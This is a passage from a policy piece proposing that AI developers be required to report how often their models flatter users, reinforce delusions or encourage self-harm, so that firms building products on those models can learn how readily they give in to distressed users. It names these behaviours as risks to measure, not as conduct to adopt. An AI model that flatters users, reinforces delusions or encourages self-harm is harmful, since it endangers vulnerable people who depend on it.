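Legislators could build on this system by requiring the same developers to report how often their models flatter users, reinforce delusions or encourage self-harm. The strongest objection is that officials with a limited budget might pay less attention to catastrophes. A separate section of the report, reviewed by staff who specialise in consumer protection, would reduce that risk.

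Such reports would also give companies that build products on these models information they now lack. A small firm could learn how readily a rented model gives in to a distressed user before using it to build a character that begs people to stay.
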